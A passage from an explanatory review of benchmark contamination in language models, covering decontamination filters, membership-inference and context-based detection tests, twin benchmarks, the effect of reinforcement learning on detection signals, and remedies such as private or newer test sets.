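| Embeddings, English model | Found | Probably found | Probably found | Probably missed |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | Found | Probably found | Probably found | Probably found |
| Embeddings, then a judge | Found | Depends on the judge's instructions | Probably found | Probably found |

The judge's result for the problem with the new price depends on whether its instructions count a problem with different numbers as the same problem, and researchers disagree about that. Spiesberger and colleagues used different instructions for their two programming benchmarks. For MBPP, the first judge had to decide whether the training task was the same as the test task or included it. For CodeForces, it had to decide whether seeing the training problem could help solve the test problem. The shares of duplicates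 in the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

### Catch rates on real duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues applied published decontamination procedures to the duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo 3's training data. The table shows the share of pairs each procedure would have removed. They did not run the two methods designed for computer code on CodeForces, where the texts are mostly prose.

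| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule (50 shared characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's rule (shared 13-gram) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash plus 13-gram overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detection of copied code | – | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, threshold 0.8 | – | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

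No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together they removed 125 of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs and almost none of the MBPP ones.

These figures are low partly because many of the duplicates are different problems that use the same algorithm, which a search for shared wording isn't designed to find. The Olmo team had also filtered the data before the study, so some of the duplicates that are easiest to find may already have been removed.

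But the methods also missed many nearly identical texts. About 176 of the CodeForces pairs matched nearly word for word, so at least 51 of these were missed by all the methods. In one such pair, both texts describe a game in which Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, with the same rules and input limits. The training version shortens the introduction and puts the rules in a list.

Spiesberger and colleagues also reviewed the procedures disclosed for nine well-known models or model families. Every method the developers named compared wording. Google also mentioned a semantic method in its Gemini 2.5 report but did not specify it. The judge described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* is therefore an advance on earlier practice, although *K2-Horizon*, published a month later, still relies on 8-grams.

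### Why rare duplicates defeat a good judge

To check their first judge, Spiesberger and colleagues had it assess each of their hand-labelled pairs ten times. It accepted as duplicates at least 96% of the pairs that were exact or reworded versions of the same problem. When the training problem was more general than the test problem, it missed more pairs, 30.4% for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category.

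Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how common duplicates are among the texts that the judge reads. If *p* is the share of duplicates, *r* is the share of them that the judge finds, and *f* is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *r* · *p* / [*r* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)]

Suppose a judge finds 80% of duplicates and wrongly flags 5.5% of other texts. The table shows its expected results on 10,000 texts at the two duplicate rates that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for MBPP, which are 40% among selected candidates and 4 in 10,000 for each test item in the whole corpus.

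| Texts | Duplicates | Duplicates found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from embedding search | 4,000 | 3,200 | 330 | 91% |
| Random texts from the corpus | 4 | About 3 | About 550 | 0.6% |

The judge is equally good in both cases, but in the second, harmless texts outnumber duplicates by about 2,500 to 1. It could wrongly flag at most about one harmless text in 3,100 there for at least half of its flags to be correct.

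A developer who removed every flagged text could end up deleting nearly the whole corpus. Each text has to be compared with many test items, so false alarms add up just as they do when one item is compared with many texts.

The 5.5% false-alarm rate is probably too high for random texts. It comes from MBPP pairs in which the training text solved part of the test problem, and these are harder to reject than unrelated text. The judge made no errors on 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs, but that is far too few to establish an error rate below one in 3,100. The *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* judge also seems to have a lower false-alarm rate than 5.5%. It flagged only about 3% of its real candidate pairs as severe, so its rate on them cannot have been much higher than 3%.

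A lower error rate helps, but most of the flags would still be wrong. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a smaller model to recognise MBPP duplicates, using the first judge's decisions as the correct answers. It found 89% of the duplicates in a validation set and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other texts. At 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts, only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

This is why practical systems select candidate pairs before using a judge. Selection raises the share of duplicates among the pairs the judge sees, but the judge can't find duplicates that the selection missed. If embedding search selects half of the duplicates and the judge recognises 80% of those, the system finds 40% of them. The judge's catch rate on selected pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much contamination remains in the corpus.

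### A detector with several levels

Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, combines several kinds of evidence to find contamination in synthetic training data. The detector has four levels:

- The token level uses the model's word probabilities to look for signs that it has seen a test item.
- The semantic level flags a training text only if it has a high embedding similarity to a test item, belongs to a cluster near the benchmark, and fits an unusual statistical pattern.
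- The reasoning level compares the structure, steps and arguments of worked solutions.
- The last level checks whether the model's accuracy drops when the test questions are reworded.

The first and last levels test the model's behaviour rather than searching the training data. Mehta tried the detector on 200 questions from MMLU, 150 from GSM8K and 100 from HumanEval, with four kinds of deliberately constructed contamination. Three researchers decided which texts counted as contaminated. The table shows the F1 scores of the detector and some of the competing methods.

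| Constructed material | Shared 13-gram | Embeddings | Embeddings, then GPT-4 | Mehta's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact questions | 0.925 | 0.520 | 0.780 | 0.960 |
| Paraphrases | 0.400 | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.875 |
| Related problems, not paraphrases | 0.165 | 0.490 | 0.550 | 0.755 |
| Similar reasoning steps | 0.210 | – | – | 0.650 |

For both the n-gram search and the new detector, scores fall from exact questions to similar reasoning, as expected if looser matches are harder to find. Embedding search is an exception, because it got its second-lowest score on exact copies. An exact copy has the highest possible similarity, so the search should have found them all. If it did, its F1 of 0.52 means that almost two thirds of its flags were false alarms, which suggests a badly chosen threshold.

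The 26.5% improvement on related problems given in the abstract is over embedding search. The detector's lead over the two-step method with GPT-4, which scored higher than embedding search, was 0.205. The detector may also do worse on real data. The test is small, the contamination is artificial, and Mehta does not report what share of the texts was contaminated, so the scores cannot be converted into a precision for a real corpus. The third row also depends on the researchers' opinion that related mathematics problems count as contamination. Others would call the same texts practice material and count every flag on them as a false alarm.

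### Facts about a benchmark and shared topics

All these searches need a rule for what counts as a match. For an exact copy, anyone can check whether the rule is met. For a reworded item, people can usually agree on whether two texts set the same problem. Researchers have not agreed on a rule for matches at the information level or for texts that share only a topic, and a better search program would not supply one.

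An article about the price of bread has something in common with the baker's problem, as does every page on multiplication. A developer could remove every text above a similarity threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary and the removed texts would include much of what a model needs to learn arithmetic. Singh and colleagues raise the same problem for texts that state a fact a benchmark tests.

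A program can look for facts about a benchmark by searching for its name, but many of the pages it finds would only report a model's score or link to the data. The search could also miss pages that reveal something useful without naming the benchmark, such as an exam board's statement that its answer key favours one letter. Someone would still have to decide which facts could give a model an unfair advantage.

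Singh and colleagues' method, which looks at the effect on scores, does not help here either. It needs clean items for comparison, and a fact such as "most answers are C" can affect every item.

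## Testing the model itself: why weaker exposure leaves weaker signs

Searching for benchmark items requires the training data, which most companies keep private, so everyone else has to look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour. Researchers call the basic task of inferring from that behaviour whether a given text was in the training data membership inference. If Xu and colleagues are right about detection, the signs should get weaker from the label level down to the semantic level.

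### AUC

A membership test gives each text a score, and a higher score means that exposure is more likely. The usual measure of such a test is its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random unseen text:

AUC = (pairs in which the seen text scores higher + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs of a seen and an unseen text

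Suppose three seen texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unseen texts score 0.6 and 0.3. Pairing each seen text with each unseen text gives six pairs. The seen text scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers also calculate AUC for whole datasets, which are easier to tell apart than single texts because averaging over many texts removes much of the noise.

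### Loss and Min-K%

The simplest test uses low loss as a sign of exposure, but low loss can also mean that a text is easy to predict. Min-K% averages the loss over only the least probable tokens in the text. In the baker's problem, the number 12 is hard to guess, so a model that gives it a high probability may have seen the problem before. Another variant, Zlib, divides the loss by the text's compressed size to correct for repetitive wording.

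These tests look weak when the seen and unseen texts are closely matched. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine kinds of training text for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, with unseen texts of similar wording and, where possible, similar date and quality. A program given only the words of the texts, without the model, could not separate the two groups (AUC 0.50). Averaged across four model sizes, the AUC was 0.65 for loss, 0.66 for Min-K% and 0.68 for Zlib, the highest of 15 tests that needed no labelled examples.

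Zlib detected midtraining data better (0.78) than pretraining data (0.59). Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of text, because curated mathematics problems, such as those in GSM8K, were much easier to detect than anything else. This is somewhat encouraging for detecting benchmark contamination, since benchmarks often contain such problems.

All these tests work only if training on a text lowers its loss noticeably more than training on similar texts does. After a model has trained on thousands of arithmetic exercises, its loss on a new one may be almost as low as on one from the training data. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, cite evidence from Fu and colleagues that such signals may become much less informative at the scale of pretraining.

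Loss can reveal exposure at both the data level and the label level, because the question's wording is in the training data either way. It is a poor way to distinguish the two. An investigator could measure the loss on the label alone, but any capable model gives "36" a high probability after the baker's problem, whether or not it has seen the answer.

Rewording weakens the signal considerably. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math, which had trained on the official training sets of GSM8K and MATH, by testing it on original and reworded versions of those training problems. This reverses the usual case, in which the training data contains the reworded text. One loss-based test flagged 73% of the original MATH problems but only 19% of the reworded ones. Even 73% was below that test's 85% threshold for classifying a benchmark as contaminated. Loss on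 the test items also gives no direct evidence of information-level exposure or shared topics.

### The benchmark's published order

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Oren and colleagues that compares a model's loss on a benchmark in its published order with its loss on the same items in random order. If the model has never seen the file, its loss should not be systematically lower for the published order. With 999 random orders, the published one would have the lowest loss by chance only once in a thousand times.

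This test has an advantage over ordinary loss scores because it compares different orderings of the same items. How easy the items are to predict therefore doesn't matter, and the investigator needs no unseen texts. But the published order has to be arbitrary. If the benchmark's builders sorted the questions by subject, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen it.

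The test can detect a leaked file with or without labels, so it covers the data and label levels. It would miss questions that reached the training data one at a time through forum posts, and probably also a finetuning set whose items the developer had shuffled. A translated file in the original order might leave a faint trace, but reworded items scattered across the web would not. The test can't detect exposure to facts about the benchmark or texts on the same topic, because these have no item order.

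### Completing a cut-off item

A model may also be able to complete an item when given its beginning, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. A long word-for-word completion is very strong evidence that the model has seen the item. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, since a model can benefit from having seen an item without being able to recite it.

Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each question and let it write 16 continuations. They measured the overlap between the best continuation and the real text on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted how often at least one attempt reached the correct answer.

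| Version of the training problems | Overlap, GSM8K | Overlap, MATH | Correct answer, GSM8K | Correct answer, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.62 | 39.8% | 38.6% |
| Reworded | 0.21 | 0.27 | 17.6% | 19.1% |

Completion therefore works best at the data and label levels, when the wording is intact. Asking the model to reproduce the question reveals data-level exposure, and asking for a distinctive answer, such as a long code patch, can reveal label-level exposure. A short label like "36" proves nothing, because the model could have calculated it. The method is little use when the model has seen only related problems or material on the same topic, because there is no particular text to complete.

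### Context from the same benchmark

Zawalski and colleagues developed CoDeC, which tests whether an example from the same benchmark helps the model predict an item. It measures the average log probability of the item's tokens, first with the item alone and then with the example in front of it. It might, for instance, put a problem about a florist before the baker's problem.

A model new to the benchmark can pick up its style from the florist problem, which makes the baker's problem easier to predict. A model that has trained on the benchmark already knows the style, and the extra text may disturb its recall. The score is the share of items that become harder to predict:

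score = number of items with log P(item after the example) < log P(item alone) / number of items

On 13 open models, CoDeC separated whole datasets in the training data from newer ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999 compared with 0.757 for loss and 0.785 for Min-K%. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning, and found that nearly all unseen datasets scored below 60%. But the test failed on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text.

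CoDeC needs token probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that return only text. The model predicts the next token at up to 16 positions in a document, with and without three similar documents in front of it. The score is based on the positions where the added text changes whether the prediction is correct, and it is the share of those where a correct prediction becomes wrong. Only about 10% of positions change in this way, so the test concentrates on places where the document shares a phrase with the added text.

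They tested 11 open models on 100 documents per dataset. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, they recognised 116 of 129 seen datasets with their method and 21 with loss, counting a dataset once for each model that had seen it. The middle column of the table gives the AUC for whole datasets in this comparison.

| Test | Training data and newer datasets | Randomly assigned exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.59 | 0.85 |
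| Min-K% | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Zlib | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| CoDeC | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Lau and colleagues' method | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Most of the unseen datasets in the middle column were newer than the training data, so a test could succeed partly by recognising newer text. Lau and colleagues checked this with a classifier that used only the documents and no language model, and it reached an AUC of 0.72. For the last column, they finetuned models on datasets chosen at random from a common pool, so that date and style could not reveal which ones a model had seen. Their method still worked, but it no longer beat loss or Min-K% by much, if at all.

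The two columns differ in the type of training as well as in dates. Finetuning on a few small datasets leaves a much stronger trace than pretraining on a huge corpus, which probably explains why loss did so much better in the second experiment. Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the new method responds to exposure. When a small model had trained on GSM8K but not MBPP, the method gave GSM8K a score of 0.53 and MBPP a score of 0.07. The pattern reversed when the model had trained on MBPP but not GSM8K.

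The datasets seen in training in the main comparison were large parts of a training corpus, such as its Wikipedia articles or computer code. An AUC of 0.95 on those is weak evidence that the method could detect a few copies of a 500-question test among trillions of tokens.

Lau and colleagues also tested five commercial or recently released models, but the results were inconclusive. When two Claude models were given no added context, about 93% of their replies were in an assistant's voice and did not continue the document. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.25 on MMLU, which has been public for years, and 0.52 on the 2026 AIME competition. A very capable model already predicts most of MMLU's words without help, so the added text can correct few predictions.

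Context tests can detect exposure at the data and label levels, and some at the semantic level. When Zawalski and colleagues finetuned a model on MMLU, the test also gave high scores to MMLU questions the model had not seen. Training on altered versions of questions raised the scores of the originals too. But the score can't distinguish between these kinds of exposure or show whether the labels leaked, especially since Zawalski and colleagues recommend using only the question text. The test is also not designed to detect whether a model has seen facts about the benchmark.

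### Reworded and newly written twins

A twin benchmark measures score inflation more directly. If a model scores much higher on the original questions than on equally difficult new ones, exposure probably helped. This approach will not flag a model that saw the test but gained nothing from it, which is an advantage if the purpose is to correct scores.

GSM1k is a newly written counterpart to GSM8K. According to Lan and colleagues, its creators took the very small drop in leading models' scores as a sign that those models had learned to solve such problems in general. *ConStat* uses both reworded and newly written questions to distinguish the kinds of contamination it defines.

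The way a twin differs from the original determines which kinds of exposure it can detect. A reworded twin exposes verbatim memorisation at the label level, but a model that trained on paraphrases may do equally well on both versions. A twin made of newly written questions can also expose training on reworded items, but it will miss a general advantage with that type of question, because the advantage carries over to the new questions. Data-level exposure would show up only if familiarity with the questions raised the score, and the effect is often very small.

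Contamination at the information level is easy to miss in the same way. If 70% of the labels are neutral in both the original and the twin, a model that has learned this proportion will benefit equally on both. An investigator would need a twin with a different label distribution to notice the effect.

The twin also has to be as hard as the original. If its questions are slightly harder, an uncontaminated model will look contaminated. Comparing several models with one another, as Xiao and Cheng did, helps correct for this.

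### Asking for the answer without the reasoning

A model that can reason through a problem may solve both the original and its twin, and then the comparison no longer reveals memorisation. When Qwen2.5-Math could reason at length, it solved 95.8% of the GSM8K training problems it had seen and 96.2% of comparable new ones. Lan and colleagues therefore developed the Zero-CoT Probe, which makes the model give its final answer immediately. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.)

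They built a twin for each question by rewording it and changing its numbers while keeping the same steps. The twin of the baker's problem, for example, could be about a florist who sells 14 bouquets at 4 coins each. A model that is good at mental arithmetic should do about equally well on both problems, while one that has memorised the link between the original problem and "36" should do better on the original, even when it is reworded.

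The table shows accuracy without reasoning. Both models had seen the MATH questions in training, but GSM1k appeared too late for either to have trained on it.

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1k | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1k | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |

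The GSM1k results make it less likely that the changed numbers made the arithmetic harder. In a small check, human raters also judged 94 of 100 MATH pairs to be equally difficult.

Lan and colleagues then created more realistic contamination. They finetuned Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of half the questions in Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. The probe detected the exposure on the original wording of those questions and showed no clear sign of it on the held-out half.

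To express the strength of the evidence, they convert the *p*-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large without contamination, into a "contamination confidence":

*B* = 1 / (−*e* · *p* · ln *p*), confidence = *B* / (*B* + 1)

This applies when *p* is below about 0.37, and otherwise the confidence is 0.5. A *p*-value of 0.05, the usual standard for statistical significance, gives a confidence of only 0.71. The confidence is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming a 50% chance before the test. It does not estimate the share of questions that leaked.

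The probe can detect label-level exposure and, unlike most other tests, semantic-level exposure to reworded items with their answers. It is unlikely to detect exposure to questions without answers, since these do not teach the model the link between question and answer that the probe measures. It also does not detect training on different problems with the same solution when that training helps as much with the new numbers as with the original ones. Lan and colleagues consider this improvement real ability, but Spiesberger and colleagues would count some of it as contamination.

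### What reinforcement learning does to the signs

Later training can remove the signs of exposure but leave much of the score inflation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to half the questions in six benchmarks, along with ordinary training material. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a version trained only on the ordinary material. A loss test separated seen from unseen questions with an AUC of about 0.75.

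Wang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to both versions, using problems from outside the benchmarks. The AUC fell to 0.61, but the contaminated version still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for the clean one. With more reinforcement learning, loss and Min-K% did no better than guessing, because the model now gave similar probabilities to its answers on seen and unseen questions. More finetuning on clean examples did not have this effect. They attribute the effect to a common feature of reinforcement learning algorithms that limits how strongly some answers can influence an update.

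Other kinds of later training seem less of a problem. After supervised finetuning and preference tuning, Lau and colleagues' context test worked about as well as before on two small Pythia models, but it lost some accuracy on OLMo 7B.

Test questions that enter through reinforcement learning leave a weak sign from the start. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) mixed 64 questions from MATH-500 into 640 training prompts and found a far weaker trace after reinforcement learning than when the same model learned from the questions through supervised finetuning. Reinforcement learning does not train the model to predict the stored solution, so the loss on that solution is less likely to fall. *LaRA* (2026) instead looks for differences in the model's internal layers, which outsiders cannot access in a closed model.

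### How many items a test needs

A sign that is too weak to judge one item can still be visible in the average over many. Suppose exposure raises the average test score by *d* standard deviations, and the investigator knows what the average would be without exposure. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting real exposure (the "power" of the test), the required number of items is

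*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² / *d*² ≈ 6.2 / *d*²

The two numbers in brackets come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation requires 25 items, and detecting one a tenth as large, 0.05, requires about 2,500. The table solves the formula for the smallest shift that could be detected with some well-known benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Number of items | Smallest detectable shift, in standard deviations |
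|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.45 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.18 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.07 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.04 |

A partial leak is much harder to detect. If exposure shifts the leaked items by 0.5 but only a tenth of the benchmark leaked, the average shift is 0.05, and the investigator again needs 2,500 items. If the investigator also has to estimate the average without exposure from unseen items, that number doubles to about 5,000 in each group.

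A more sensitive measure can reduce the number of questions needed. Lan and colleagues needed between 200 and 500 questions for a clear result on the Qwen2.5-Math model that had trained on paraphrases when they counted correct answers. With the probability of the answer's first token as the measure, 50 questions gave a confidence of 0.95. Models that return only text don't provide this probability.

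Comparing a model's accuracy on a benchmark and its twin reliably detects only fairly large score inflation. If a model would solve 60% of both GSM8K and an independent twin of the same size without contamination, its GSM8K score has to be inflated by almost 5 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### The missing comparison set

More items reduce chance variation, but they do not help when the comparison texts differ from the test in some way other than exposure. If the unseen texts would score 0.05 standard deviations lower even if the model saw neither set, perhaps because they are newer, a comparison with enough items to detect a shift of 0.05 will wrongly indicate exposure most of the time. Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their seen and unseen texts to measure this effect and found that the AUC could change by up to 0.42.

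A good comparison has to resemble the benchmark in everything except the exposure being tested. To test for exposure to an exact copy, the investigator can shuffle the items, reword them or write new ones, since the model will not have seen those versions. To test for exposure to reworded copies, the investigator can write new problems with different numbers.

Such a comparison set is hard to build when a model has seen only text that shares a question's meaning or topic. To find out whether articles about bread prices helped a model with the baker's problem, an investigator would need equally difficult questions on a subject the model had read nothing comparable about. Every capable model has read about prices and multiplication. Questions remote enough to be unrelated to its training would probably also be harder, so a lower score on them would not show that the articles had inflated the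 original score.

Zawalski and colleagues ran into this problem with datasets that were supposed to be unseen. Some of these, including recent news articles, product reviews and a book newly added to Project Gutenberg, scored close to 60% on their test. The models had read plenty of older news, reviews and books. Whether the new datasets count as seen depends on how much similarity the investigator counts as exposure.

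Comparing models instead of texts has the same weakness. Zawalski and colleagues recommend including, for comparison, an older model that cannot have trained on the benchmark. This works reasonably well for a recent leak, but the older model has also trained on related text, and it differs from the new one in ability. A model trained on nothing about the topic would be a cleaner comparison, but it could not do the task.

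### Exceptions to the detection claim

Rewording weakens most of these signs, as the detection claim predicts, but label-level contamination is not always easy to detect. Wang and colleagues finetuned several advanced reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions as the last step of training. The average score of one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet most of the detection tests they tried separated seen from held-out questions little better than chance. The model had also become more confident on the held-out questions, which removed the contrast these tests rely on.

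An outsider testing a closed model may have neither its token probabilities nor a version from before reinforcement learning. Training on complete test items with their answers could then inflate the model's score without any current test reliably detecting it. The survey's description of label-level detection as relatively straightforward applies much more to a developer with access to the training data than to an outside tester.

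Some information-level exposure, by contrast, is easy to find. Anyone can ask a model how many questions are in GSM8K's test set, and the *DCR* test sheet includes a similar question about LIAR2. Zawalski and colleagues also cite Golchin and Surdeanu's finding that some models could recreate a benchmark's questions from its name alone, which is evidence of data-level exposure as well.

A correct answer shows that the model knows a fact about the benchmark, but not that this knowledge has changed its score. Testing the model on a twin of the benchmark with a different label distribution could help show whether it has, although the model might also have learned to favour "neutral" from other sentiment data.

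## Which remedy works against which kind of exposure

No test detects every kind of exposure, so benchmark builders and model developers also try to prevent exposure or limit its effect. Angulo and colleagues group contamination by which remedies fail to stop it. This grouping is more useful for choosing a remedy than the survey's ranking by severity.

### Contamination sorted by remedy

They distinguish four types of contamination that happen during training:

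- **Direct:** The test item itself reached the training data, in any form. A web page with the baker's problem counts, and so does a paraphrase or a translation. Keeping the test private prevents this.
- **Derivative:** The training data contain the material from which someone wrote the item. For example, a private test in clinical genomics may consist of questions based on published case reports. The questions never leak, but a model that has read the reports can recall the answers. Builders can counter this with questions whose answer no single source states.
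- **Temporal:** The model learned how something turned out after the period the question is about. Suppose a question asks which gene probably causes a disease, given only the evidence from before the discovery. A model trained after the discovery can simply recall the gene. The remedy is to ask about matters that were still unresolved when the training data ended.
- **Distributional:** The item is new, but its pattern is so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Such a model may solve a new word problem and then fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Testing it on altered or newly generated items can expose this.

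The fifth type, acquired contamination, occurs when a model finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web, so controlling the training data cannot prevent it.

The usual remedy for each type of exposure does not remove the next type. Keeping the genomics test private does not remove the case reports from the web, and a new problem can still follow an old pattern. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a private test set stops only direct contamination.

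### How the types fit the four levels

The two classifications overlap, but they divide the same training texts differently.

| Training text | Level in the survey | Type by remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The baker's question followed by "36" | Label | Direct |
| The baker's question alone | Data | Direct |
| "Twelve rolls went for 3 coins apiece, so the bakery took in 36 coins." | Semantic | Direct |
| The textbook chapter on which the problem is based | Semantic | Derivative |
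| A solved problem about a florist | Semantic | Distributional |
| A report of the outcome that a test question asks the model to predict | Semantic at most | Temporal |
| "Most answers in this benchmark are whole numbers below 100." | Information | No clear counterpart |

The semantic level splits into several types, which explains why no single remedy works for all of it.

The information level is hard to match to a remedy. Angulo and colleagues class information about the whole population of items as distributional, which seems to include how often each label occurs. But the usual remedy for that type is to change names and numbers, which doesn't change the proportion of labels. Temporal leaks have no level of their own in the survey, and acquired contamination fits none of its levels because it does not happen in training.

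### What each remedy stops

The table shows whether each remedy stops a model from gaining an advantage through each kind of exposure. The entries follow from how the remedies work and the experiments described earlier.

| Remedy | Label and data levels | Reworded items | Source documents | Similar problems | Facts about the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Mostly | Rarely | No | No | No |
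| Private test set | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only if the facts stay private too |
| Items newer than the training data | Yes | Yes | Only if the sources are new too | No | No |
| Altered or regenerated items | Yes, if the answers change | Yes, if the answers change | No | Partly | Partly |

**Filtering** works for copies that keep the original wording, but the usual filters miss most semantic duplicates. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers typically filter at one fixed point. Test material can return later through further pretraining or through synthetic data from a contaminated model.

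Benchmark builders can make filtering easier with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that they put in every file so that developers can discard any document containing it. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the practice began with the benchmark BIG-bench in 2022. It works well for copies of whole files, but someone who quotes a single question on a forum, or translates or rewords one, will probably leave the string out.

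**Private test sets** stay private only if nobody sends the questions to a company that may train on them. *TRUCE* (2024) cites a review of published research in which 42% of the papers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by running benchmarks on these models. The review counted about 4.7 million exposed items from 263 benchmarks. A prompt usually contains the question but not the answer, so most of these leaks were probably at the data level.

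One way to avoid such leaks is to run the model on the benchmark owner's computers, or in a secure environment that protects both the model and the test. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that this limits how often people can test, costs too much for many open-source developers and is often impractical for companies that keep their models secret. It also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

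**Newer items** can be convincing evidence against a leak. The commentary *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) argues that contamination "is ruled out" for Claude Opus 4.8's score of 96.7 on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, because the exam took place after the model's training data ended. This timing is a good argument that the model didn't train on copies of those problems, but it could still have trained on older olympiad problems with similar solutions. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI built a security test from software vulnerabilities of June to August 2026. That test has the same limitation, because new vulnerabilities can resemble old ones.

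New items also protect a test only briefly. ArXivMath is a benchmark of research mathematics with new problems drawn each month from the abstracts of recent papers. In Anthropic's test, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools on the June 2026 problems. But the model's knowledge also extends to June 2026, and Anthropic did not check whether the abstracts were in the training data. Outsiders cannot verify such cutoff dates, and later stages of training can add newer material. Replacing the items regularly helps, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare.

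**Altered items** prevent a model from succeeding by recalling a particular answer. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a newly written, private counterpart of GSM8K on which some model families' accuracy fell by up to 13%. Angulo and colleagues suggest choosing the alterations before the test and reporting the scores on both versions. A larger gap than chance would explain is then evidence that the model relies on the familiar form.

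A model that scores as well on new items as on the original ones may still have an inflated score. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, practice with MuSR's murder mysteries also improved performance on unseen ones, so testing with newly generated mysteries would probably leave most of the inflation in place. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the program that generates a test because it stays useful longer than any fixed set of items, but a developer could also use it to produce unlimited practice material.

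Altering the test helps against information-level exposure only if it changes the fact that distorts the score, for example by shuffling the answer options so that no letter is correct more often than the others.

**A control benchmark** from the same domain can show that a gain is limited to the original benchmark, though it doesn't prevent exposure. It can do this even when the gain comes from knowing the label distribution, so it is one of the few remedies that can help at the information level. It fails if it has also leaked or has the same quirks as the original.

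### Benchmarks that models cannot easily train on

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. Their idea relies on keys and values, two sets of numbers that a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, calculates for every token at each layer. Once it has these numbers, the model can write an answer without the question's text, but ordinary training requires that text.

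The builder would therefore run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish

({*K*⁽ˡ⁾, *V*⁽ˡ⁾} for layers *l* = 1 to *L*, *h*⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾, *Y*)

where *K* and *V* are the keys and values, *h* is the model's internal state at the last token just before the final layer, and *Y* is the correct answer in plain text. To test a different model, the tester would convert the numbers into that model's internal format, using a mapping calculated from the two models' parameters.

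For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a file of the keys and values for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, while the text itself would fit in about half a megabyte. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite research in which keeping only 0.7% of the keys and values had little effect on a model's performance, which would reduce the file to about 350 megabytes. Testers also have to calculate a mapping for each new pair of models, although they can reuse it for other benchmarks.

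The format would protect against the same kinds of exposure as a private test set, except that anyone could count the labels in the published answers. It suits tests in which each item is one question with one answer, but not long conversations or tasks in which a model's actions change what it sees next. Someone may be able to reconstruct the questions from the keys and values. Such attacks work on an older form of the Transformer's attention mechanism, which the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 uses, and are much less effective on newer forms.

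A developer could probably still cheat by training the model to produce the published answer from the stored numbers. The format protects better against accidental copying, because a web crawler would collect no readable questions. So far the format is only a proposal, and the evidence that converted questions would work in other models comes from experiments with related methods.

### An audit of disclosure

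Readers can judge a score only if they know which of these remedies were applied. Angulo and colleagues asked two outside coders to check 38 documents: 12 system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by third-party evaluators. For the first capability score in each document, the coders graded the information about each type of contamination as complete, partial or absent.

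| Type of contamination | Complete information | Complete or partial information |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% |
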